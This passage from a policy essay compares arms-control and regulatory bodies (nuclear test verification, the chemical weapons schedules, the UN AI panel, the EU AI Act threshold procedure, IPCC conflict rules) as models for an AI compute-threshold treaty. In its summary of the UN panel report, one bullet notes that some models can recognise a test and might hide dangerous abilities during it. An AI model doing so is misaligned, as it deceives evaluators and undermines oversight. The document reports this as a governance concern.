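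The treaty is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Eight of them have never ratified it, and Russia has revoked its ratification. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs the monitoring network anyway, with about nine-tenths of its planned stations working. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

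Without a treaty in force, though, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, and a country can stop sending data without breaking a binding duty. Several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data for a time after an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019. The data centre sends its analysis to the member governments, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. This is probably one reason why rivals can accept the centre.

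### Measuring a limit of 150 kilotons

Scher and colleagues expect numerical limits to prevent disputes over wording, and they cite another test treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, as a precedent. Its limit of 150 kilotons for underground tests was clear, but the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how to measure a test's yield.

Seismologists estimated an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of its seismic waves:

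*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub> *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the geology. Hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion registered a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. Seismologists have used *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the Soviet site. A Soviet test of magnitude 6.1 would be estimated at about 490 kilotons with the Nevada constants, more than three times the limit, but at about 160 kilotons with the Soviet ones, which is within the margin of error.

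American analysts applied a correction for this, but they disagreed about how large it should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. To calibrate the methods, each country needed explosions of known yield at the other's test site, but yields were secret. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests from close by. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after they signed it.

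### Trying out AI verification in advance

An expert group on AI verification could begin in the same way, with a mandate that committed nobody to a limit. Scher and colleagues leave several monitoring details to unwritten annexes, which joint trials could help fill in. For example, a volunteer could run a known mix of training jobs and ordinary use of finished models in a data centre. American and Chinese experts would try to tell them apart with agreed instruments, then check their answers against the actual mix. The trials would show how often each method missed a training run or raised a false alarm, and how much commercial information it revealed.

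Critics could fairly reply that technical talks can become a substitute for decisions, since governments carried out hundreds of nuclear tests while the seismic experts were meeting. AI experts would also have less time, because a verification method designed for one generation of chips may not work on the next, whereas seismic waves behaved the same way in 1996 as in 1976. Trials of AI verification would need access to chips in the United States and China, while stations in Norway or Australia could detect Soviet explosions without Moscow's permission.

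Even so, preparation seems worth the modest cost. Experts could repeat the trials with new chips, and governments that suddenly wanted a treaty after a crisis would at least know which checks worked. The seismic group's work does not appear to have created the will for a test ban, which came mostly from the end of the Cold War.

### Changing the chemical weapons lists

Drafters of AI treaties also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues, for example, draw on its procedure for technical changes and its short-notice "challenge inspections". The convention, in force since 1997, bans every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including those not on its three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few or no peaceful uses.

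An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which a majority of all member states vote in favour and nobody votes against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a faster route for administrative and technical changes to its annexes:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who circulates it.
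2. The Director-General evaluates its consequences within 60 days.
3. The Executive Council, a political body of 41 states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
4. The recommendation stands unless a member state objects within another 90 days.
5. If one does, the Conference of all member states decides at its next session. It looks for consensus, but can decide by a two-thirds vote.
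6. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets another period.

A single objection therefore moves the decision to a larger body and delays it, but does not block the change or exempt the objecting state. If nobody objects, a change can take effect in about 360 days, because the Director-General's 60 days run at the same time as the Council's 90.

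The convention also avoids much of the argument that defeated the missile-defence agreements. All changes to its annex of listed chemicals go through the fast procedure, even though a new entry can create new duties. The main text of an AI treaty could likewise require every change to its compute thresholds to follow the technical procedure, which would make it harder for a government to claim later that a particular change needed ratification.

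However, the fast procedure does not cover all technical provisions. Governments excluded the rules on challenge inspections and parts of the annex on confidential information. They were evidently more willing to let a majority add a chemical to a list than to let it change who could enter their facilities or see their secrets. If American and Chinese negotiators felt the same, they might accept a quick procedure for thresholds but still insist on a veto over inspection rules.

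### How Novichok agents reached the list

Governments first used this procedure to add chemicals to the schedules after poisonings in England in 2018. On 4 March, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury in June killed a woman. OPCW experts confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any schedule.

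The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Six weeks later Russia made a rival proposal, with its own list of Novichok-type agents and a different class of nerve agents, the carbamates. Two decisions in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) give most of the dates:

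| Step | American, Canadian and Dutch proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | Recommends adoption, 14 January 2019 | Considers it but does not recommend adoption, 25 February 2019 |
| Objection within 90 days | Yes | Yes |
| Revised text | None | September 2019 |
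| Adoption by the Conference | 27 November 2019 | 27 November 2019 |
| Effect | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The decisions do not name the states that objected, but Russia presumably objected to the Western proposal. Without an objection, that proposal could have taken effect in October 2019. The objection added about eight months to the process, which took 600 days in total.

The delay gave the four governments time to negotiate. They held consultations between June and August 2019, which OPCW staff joined, and Russia then revised its proposal in light of the Director-General's evaluation. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day. Russia's additions included an agent outside the chemical families in the Western proposal, so the competing proposals produced a fuller list.

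Russia also had reason to think it could lose a vote. In June 2018 the Conference had voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let OPCW staff identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Article XV gave Russia no veto over the Western proposal, so Russia did better by getting some of its own chemicals accepted.

A 600-day wait would be long for an AI threshold, because the computation needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold in that time at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite. It would fall threefold even in the 360 days that a change takes without an objection. The wait did less harm with Novichoks because the general ban already made their use as weapons illegal, and only the rules on declarations and inspections had to be updated. MIRI's draft has a similar general duty not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward" artificial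 superintelligence. This duty could cover some dangerous work below an outdated threshold, but developers and governments would disagree much more about what it forbids than they do about nerve agents.

### What the chemical weapons experts were told

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 experts who advise the Director-General on developments in science and technology. The Director-General can pass their advice on to governments, but the board has no vote on the schedules and cannot propose changes to them, since only a member state may do that.

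The board also depends on others for information. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist who had worked in the Soviet weapons programme, published chemical structures for Novichoks in a 2008 memoir. Yet before the convention's 2013 review conference, the board reported that it had too little information to comment on the agents' existence or properties. Governments that knew more had reasons to keep quiet. Russia denied having had such a programme, and other countries worried that open discussion would help anyone who wanted to make the agents. The board's position changed only after the Salisbury poisonings, when OPCW laboratories had samples to analyse and the Director-General asked the board for advice on new nerve agents.

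An AI technical body could be in the same position if it had to rely on what governments and companies chose to disclose. A company that found a much more efficient training method would want to keep it from competitors, and its government might want to keep it from rival states, even though the method would make the treaty's threshold too high. MIRI's draft allows officials to test permitted models, which would reveal some of these advances, but only after a developer had used them in a model the officials could examine.

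## The UN scientific panel on AI and the EU's power to change a threshold

Two expert bodies for AI already exist. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can only assess evidence. In the European Union (EU), a scientific panel advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can change a compute threshold in the law without new legislation. The EU's arrangement is much closer to what drafters of an AI treaty want, but it relies on institutions that rival powers don't share.

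### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN General Assembly created the panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they can add shorter briefs on particular themes.

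The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI. The panel presents its report there, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of each meeting, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to adopt rules.

Governments could nominate candidates for the panel, but the call was also open to others. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer Plus, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany have two members each.

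The Assembly normally makes such appointments without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying he had close links to Russian state institutions.

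The United States could have blocked the appointments if the General Assembly had needed consensus. Losing the vote did it little harm, because nothing the panel writes is binding. A body with power over training runs would probably have faced much stronger resistance from the United States and other countries.

### What the first report found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel's members had full discretion over the content, whereas governments approve an IPCC summary line by line. That discretion made the report quick to write, but no government has committed itself to any of the findings.

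Much of the report concerns the difficulty of measuring what AI can do. The panel gives several reasons:

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training.
- Some models can recognise a test and might hide dangerous abilities during it.
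- AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can behave differently with other tools or alongside other agents.

Several leading developers now hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. But they define these thresholds themselves, and the panel found no standard method or outside check for them. It concludes that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because they may have to act before the evidence is clear or wait until it is too late.

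The panel also thinks that evaluators should examine the whole system in use, including its tools and users, not just the model. This is awkward for a treaty based on training compute, which measures only the computation used to train the model. Two companies could give the same model very different tools, and the compute figure would be the same.

Yearly reports may be too infrequent to keep up with AI. The panel's own report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow between threefold and eightfold between annual reports. The panel can publish its thematic briefs at any time, which could help.

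The panel also found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. These shares bear on who would have to accept a limit. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence of how well they work.

### How governments received it

Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the launch (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026). A few days later, the panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI before (Noroeste, *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*).

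Many of these governments had priorities other than the panel's warnings about dangerous models. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions before the Dialogue, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups put safety first. China had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The panel published a brief on capacity-building on 22 November.

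Some governments asked for common technical rules. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. These would help prepare for a treaty, since two countries can't apply the same limit if they count different things. The Dialogue itself ended with general calls for cooperation. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among the UN's 193 members is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

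### A different report with the same chair

Readers often confuse the UN panel's work with the International AI Safety Report, partly because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads both. The Safety Report came out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio describes a mandate backed by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, with the IPCC as an inspiration.

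The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on risks and safeguards. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, with support from an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations (Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026)). The UN panel also covers jobs, education, culture and human rights. The panel takes some of its evidence from the Safety Report, including the account of the evidence dilemma. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

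The Safety Report is probably the more useful guide to the technical risks for a treaty negotiator. The UN panel has broader political support, because the General Assembly created it and appointed its members.

### What the UN panel cannot do

The resolution does not let the panel set or recommend a compute threshold for governments to adopt. Nor can the panel inspect a data centre or require a company to hand over test results. It can consult outside experts, but its task is to summarise existing research. If a developer discovers a much cheaper training method and keeps it secret, the panel may not find out until someone publishes it. The chemical weapons advisers similarly knew little about Novichoks before the Salisbury attack.

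The UN panel's remit also excludes military AI, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. An AI treaty could hardly leave out military AI, since an army could train a dangerous model in its own data centre.

The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it holds a review at the session that begins in September 2027, less than two years after the panel's members took office.

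### The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a compute threshold that already applies to companies. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Systemic risk roughly means a danger, for example to public health or security, that is large enough to affect the whole EU market. The FLOP count includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

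The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft. Unlike that limit, it allows a company to train and sell a model above it, but the company must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

The threshold creates only a presumption, so the law can still work when the number is too high or too low for a particular model. A company with a model above the threshold can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities, its training data and its number of users. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. MIRI's limit has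 no such flexibility at the lower end, except through the approval of individual runs.

### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51(3) tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It does so through a delegated act, a measure by which the Commission changes a detail of a law under powers that the legislature has given it. The procedure in Article 97 has these steps:

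1. The Commission prepares a new figure and consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It adopts the delegated act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months.
4. If neither objects, the new figure takes effect. It can do so earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

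Parliament can reject the change by an absolute majority, which is 361 of its 720 members. The Council can reject it with the votes of 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither can amend it. A single government that opposes a new threshold therefore needs 19 allies or a majority in Parliament to block it, whereas in MIRI's November draft one government's objection is enough.

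Parliament or the Council can also take the power back. The delegation lasts five years and renews automatically unless either institution opposes renewal. These controls let the legislature correct the Commission without approving every update, and the legislature's silence counts as acceptance. Gehring's doubt about reading silence as consent applies less here, because both institutions have staff who follow delegated acts.

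The Act has no emergency procedure for changing the threshold, so once a change has been prepared and adopted, it normally takes at least three more months to take effect. Designating a single worrying model would probably be quicker.

### What the EU's scientific panel may do

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on how to test these models and which ones carry systemic risk.

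The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert under Article 90. It can send one to the Commission if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but hasn't been classified that way. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as having systemic risk, but it doesn't have to act.

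The EU panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if the experts need it for their work, although the Commission decides whether to send the request. The UN panel has no comparable way to get information from companies.

| | UN panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | European Commission |
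| Access to company data | Only what others publish or share | Can ask the Commission to demand it |
| Response to a dangerous model | Can describe the risk in a report or brief | Can send a qualified alert |
| Role in setting a threshold | None | Can advise, but cannot decide |

The Commission sets the threshold within limits that the legislature laid down. It must consult the member states' experts before it adopts a new threshold, but Article 97 does not require it to consult the scientific panel. The panel can recommend a lower figure, but the Commission could ignore the recommendation.

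### Has the number changed?

As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold. In 2025 its science service, the Joint Research Centre, published reports by outside researchers on how to classify general-purpose models. One examined training-compute thresholds, and another considered using a model's reach (how widely people and businesses use it) as a sign of systemic risk. The reports can inform a revision but have no legal force.

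There are reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in August 2024 would need only about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> in December 2026, so a regulator concerned with dangerous abilities would want a lower threshold. But more developers can now afford to train above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so supervising only the most advanced models would require a higher one. Article 51 allows either change and sets no date for a review, so the Commission can put off the choice.

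The Commission has meanwhile set related thresholds in its July 2025 guidelines, which didn't need approval from Parliament or the Council. The guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show companies how the Commission intends to apply the law. Their role is much the same as that of the IAEA's significant quantity.

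### Why a treaty could not simply copy the EU

The EU procedure works partly because its members had already accepted a common legal system. A delegated act that changes the AI Act applies directly in all 27 countries, without ratification. A company that thinks the Commission has exceeded its powers can ask the EU's courts to annul a designation or a fine. The EU's founding treaties allow the legislature to delegate only "non-essential" parts of a law, and the courts can decide whether the Commission has stayed within that limit.

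The United States and Russia had no such court when American senators objected that the 1997 missile-defence agreements changed the ABM Treaty in substance. A US-China treaty would probably leave such disputes to the two governments. American judges might not help resolve them either, given how they treated the Montreal Protocol's decisions on methyl bromide.

The Commission can also enforce the rules directly against companies. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a dangerous model off the market. An international agency would normally have to ask a government to punish one of its own companies.

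Most of the companies above the EU threshold are American or Chinese, so most EU governments had few national champions to protect when they gave the Commission the power to change it. Under a global treaty, the US and Chinese governments would be giving up control over their own leading companies. The EU's experience shows that a quick update procedure can be written into law, but it is weak evidence that those two governments would accept one.

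The EU's AI Act also leaves gaps that a treaty would need to close. It doesn't apply to military or national security uses, and a company can avoid its rules for AI models by keeping a model off the EU market. A foreign government that trained a model for its own use would have no reason to notify the European Commission.

A treaty could still copy part of the EU design. It could let an agency revise a threshold unless a large majority of governments objects, and give the agency's experts a right to send alerts. It could also require the agency to answer those alerts, which would make them harder to ignore. The EU design has no such requirement.

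### Paris and Bridgetown, November 2026

No government has begun formal talks on a treaty with a compute threshold, but leaders made two broader appeals in November 2026.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration whose signatories promise a common framework for testing advanced models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and warn each other of serious incidents. Developers would let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build in ways to shut the models down.

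The French communiqué set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. The Next Web reported that neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories, although the American treasury secretary attended. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories, and argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to enter markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). If governments adopted that condition, it would work like the market restrictions that give ICAO's standards much of their force.

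On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management", with independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). At the close he asked them, more mildly, to "begin discussions". He wants the framework to cover common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, along with help for countries that lack the means to do this.

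Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the framework before the summit as a structure countries could use to build their own safety systems (HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). It would not be a treaty. He also pointed to an appeal by Norway and Finland, signed by 32 states and the European Commission, for control of frontier models. The summit had no negotiated outcome, and its declaration mainly urged governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in poorer countries.

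Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward his deadline. The next Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, with a new annual report from the panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*). The 2025 resolution requires the meeting's co-chairs to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments could use those consultations, six months before Guterres's deadline, to discuss shared definitions or a technical body, but they aren't obliged to agree on either.

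## How experts are chosen and kept independent

Governments are unlikely to act on a technical body's findings if they suspect that a rival government or a company shaped them. Experts are independent if they can report their conclusions without fear of losing a job, a seat on the body or access to data. Pressure may come from governments, which nominate many experts and often pay them, or from industry, which employs many others and gains or loses depending on what they find. It may also come from the body's own management, which assigns the work and decides what to publish.

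A safeguard against one of these pressures can weaken protection against another. A body that recruits from companies relies less on government scientists but brings in commercial interests. A director whom governments can't dismiss is harder for staff to challenge. After the OPCW reported in 2019 on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, leaked documents showed that two of its former inspectors disputed the report's reasoning. An inquiry ordered by the Director-General found that both had breached confidentiality, and a later OPCW investigation supported the report's main conclusion. The dispute would probably have done less damage if a trusted panel outside management had heard the technical disagreement early.

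### Who nominates and who selects

Most technical bodies separate nomination from selection, so that no government can put its own candidate on the body without others agreeing.

| Body | Who can nominate | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC author teams | Governments and observer organisations | The working group's elected officers |
| TEAP, the ozone treaty's technology panel | Governments | The parties appoint the panel, and the co-chairs of its committees appoint most committee members |
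| ICAO's Air Navigation Commission | Governments | The ICAO Council |
| UN AI panel | Anyone, through an open call | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints |

IPCC officers choose authors for their expertise, but Bommasani explains that they also look for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. Governments elect these officers, which gives them some influence over the choice of authors. Observer organisations matter most when a government stays away, as the United States has since 2025.

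TEAP aims to draw about half its members from developing countries. Its terms of reference require members to serve as individuals, whoever nominated them, and to take no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. ICAO's commissioners also serve in a personal capacity, but Article 63 of the Chicago Convention requires each state to pay its own nominees' costs. A commissioner may therefore owe ICAO independent judgement while being paid by the ministry that will decide their next job.

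Serving in a personal capacity still has some value under that arrangement. It gives experts a reason to refuse instructions, and their votes don't commit their governments, which can take a different position in the Council. But career officials still know that they work for the government. A treaty could go further by paying the experts from a common fund and guaranteeing that they can return to their old jobs.

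Guterres told the AI panel's first meeting that its members act independently of every government, company and institution, "including the United Nations" (United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions*). But the panel depends on the UN for staff. Guterres's technology envoy coordinates its secretariat, which two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, help to staff. The members control the text, but the staff who organise their work and prepare their material answer to other managers.

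The General Assembly voted on the experts as a single list, so governments could not reject individual experts they disliked. This also meant Ukraine could not reject only Russia's nominee.

### Conflicts of interest

The IPCC had no rigorous conflict-of-interest policy until a scandal over an unrelated mistake. Its 2007 assessment stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound basis in research. The IPCC acknowledged the error in early 2010. That March, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, for an outside review.

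The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) reports that the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's parent organisations, signed a $950,000 contract for the review, and that seven governments and the World Meteorological Organization also contributed. Several safeguards separated the reviewers from their funders. Science academies nominated candidates for the 12-member committee, its members were unpaid, and another 12 experts checked the draft. The committee also held public sessions and collected comments through an open questionnaire.

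The review panel blamed the glacier error on a failure to examine the existing literature and consider reviewers' comments, Deccan Herald (2010) reported. A conflict-of-interest policy would not have caught it. The panel also examined conflicts of interest, partly because critics had attacked Pachauri for advising energy companies and sitting on their boards. He said he had given away the money. The panel recommended that IPCC leaders serve only one term, and said that two terms, or 12 years, was too long for the chair. Pachauri welcomed the recommendations but declined to resign, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC in for change of climate*. Governments have since made one term the normal limit.

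The IPCC adopted a conflict policy in 2011. The current version, IPCC (2024), separates a conflict of interest from bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. A scientist who firmly believes in carbon taxes has a bias, and the IPCC handles this by putting people with other views on the same team. A scientist who owns shares in a carbon-capture company could profit directly from a chapter's conclusions, so that scientist has a conflict. The procedure works as follows:

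1. Candidates for authorship or office disclose their jobs, consulting, research funding, investments, patents and other relevant ties.
2. The officers of the working group assess the authors' forms. A conflict committee assesses the forms of candidates for the IPCC's elected offices.
3. Someone with a conflict can resolve it, for instance by selling the investment or by staying out of the relevant discussions (recusal).
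4. If the conflict remains, the person can't take part. The committee may make an exception for an author whose contribution is unique, but it must publish the conflict and its reasons.
5. Participants report any changes every year.

The policy covers only current interests, including pending job applications. It excludes past jobs that can no longer affect the person's behaviour. Authors should also avoid approving their own text on behalf of a government.

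The main weakness is that the IPCC's leaders largely police themselves. The conflict committee consists of the elected members of the IPCC's executive committee and two legal experts from its parent organisations. Its members must step aside when their own cases come up, but they still judge close colleagues. The conflict-of-interest forms stay confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. In March 2013 the committee reviewed 45 forms and found no conflicts. IPCC records show that some of its members had worried that the forms contained too little information, so the review may have missed conflicts that existed.

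TEAP has to be more open because many of its experts work for companies with a stake in its advice. Members declare their interests every year, and the Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations. A member with a conflict may have to stay out of some discussions or drafting.

Supporters of this arrangement argue that industry members know things nobody else does. Around 1990, electronics companies used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and their engineers could tell the panel which substitutes worked on their production lines. Because these companies used the chemical but didn't make it, they had little reason to protect its manufacturers and could contradict them with evidence. The argument is weaker for methyl bromide, because many of the growers and fumigators who knew most about using it also wanted to keep it. Industry knowledge therefore seems safest to rely on when a panel can recruit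 from companies whose interests differ.

Disclosure alone may do less than its supporters hope. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when the guessers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice too little, so disclosure left them worse off. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. Expert panels differ because their members know the subject and can challenge one another, but the result is still a reason to combine disclosure with recusal.

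The UN AI panel's members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The panel is less than a year old, so it has little record of what happens when someone discloses a serious conflict. An AI researcher might hold shares in a former employer that are worth more than a lifetime's academic salary, so clear rules on selling shares or stepping aside matter more than they did for most climate scientists.

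### Losing the job

Two leaders of technical bodies lost their posts within three days of each other in April 2002, after the United States turned against them.

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at the World Bank, had chaired the IPCC since 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. In February 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. The Bush administration later backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, and on 19 April 2002 governments elected him with 76 votes to Watson's 49, with seven for a third candidate.

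The memo shows what one oil company's lobbyist wanted, but it doesn't prove that the company decided the result. The United States had one vote, and many developing countries wanted a chair from a developing country. Watson had also reached the end of his term rather than being dismissed. In any body with renewable terms, governments can remove a leader they dislike by voting for someone else, without having to give a reason. The scientific findings didn't soften under Pachauri, probably because hundreds of authors write the reports and the chair doesn't control their conclusions.

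The case of José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first Director-General of the OPCW, was more serious. In 2000 the organisation's members unanimously gave him a second term, to run until 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him to go, accusing him of mismanaging the organisation and taking ill-judged initiatives. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated the case for war.

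In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council for a vote of no confidence in the Director-General, José Bustani. The motion got 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions don't count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 states were about a third of the membership.

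Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that an international organisation's officials would be exposed to political pressure if governments could remove its head at will. It also found that the OPCW had given only vague reasons and no fair procedure. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in further damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year, so the ruling compensated Bustani but came too late to protect his independence.

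MIRI's two draft AI treaties both let governments recall the Director-General. The November 2025 version requires consensus, which would have protected Bustani. The September 2025 version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, requires a two-thirds majority of a 15-member Council. It gives no grounds for recall and doesn't specify whether abstentions count. Recall would take ten votes if the rule means two-thirds of all members, but could pass by five votes to two, with eight abstentions, if it means two-thirds of votes cast. The choice between these readings would have decided Bustani's case in the OPCW's Council, where the 17 votes against him were 77 per cent of those cast but less than two-thirds of all members.

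Both drafts allow the Director-General a second term. A Director-General who wanted one would have to consider reappointment when deciding whether to lower a compute threshold over a powerful member's objections. The European Central Bank avoids this problem by giving its executive board members a single eight-year term. Only the EU's highest court can remove them early, and only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. An AI treaty could copy the long single term and let a tribunal rule on a dismissal before it takes effect. But a director who is hard to remove could also do more harm if careless or captured by one side, so the grounds for removal should include serious neglect of duty.

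### Money and staff

International bodies receive assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale, and voluntary ones, which members can withhold without breaking any rule. The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, so the American withdrawal hurt its finances immediately. The IAEA's regular budget comes from assessed contributions, and a member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. Because that penalty takes effect slowly, a large contributor can still cause trouble by paying late.

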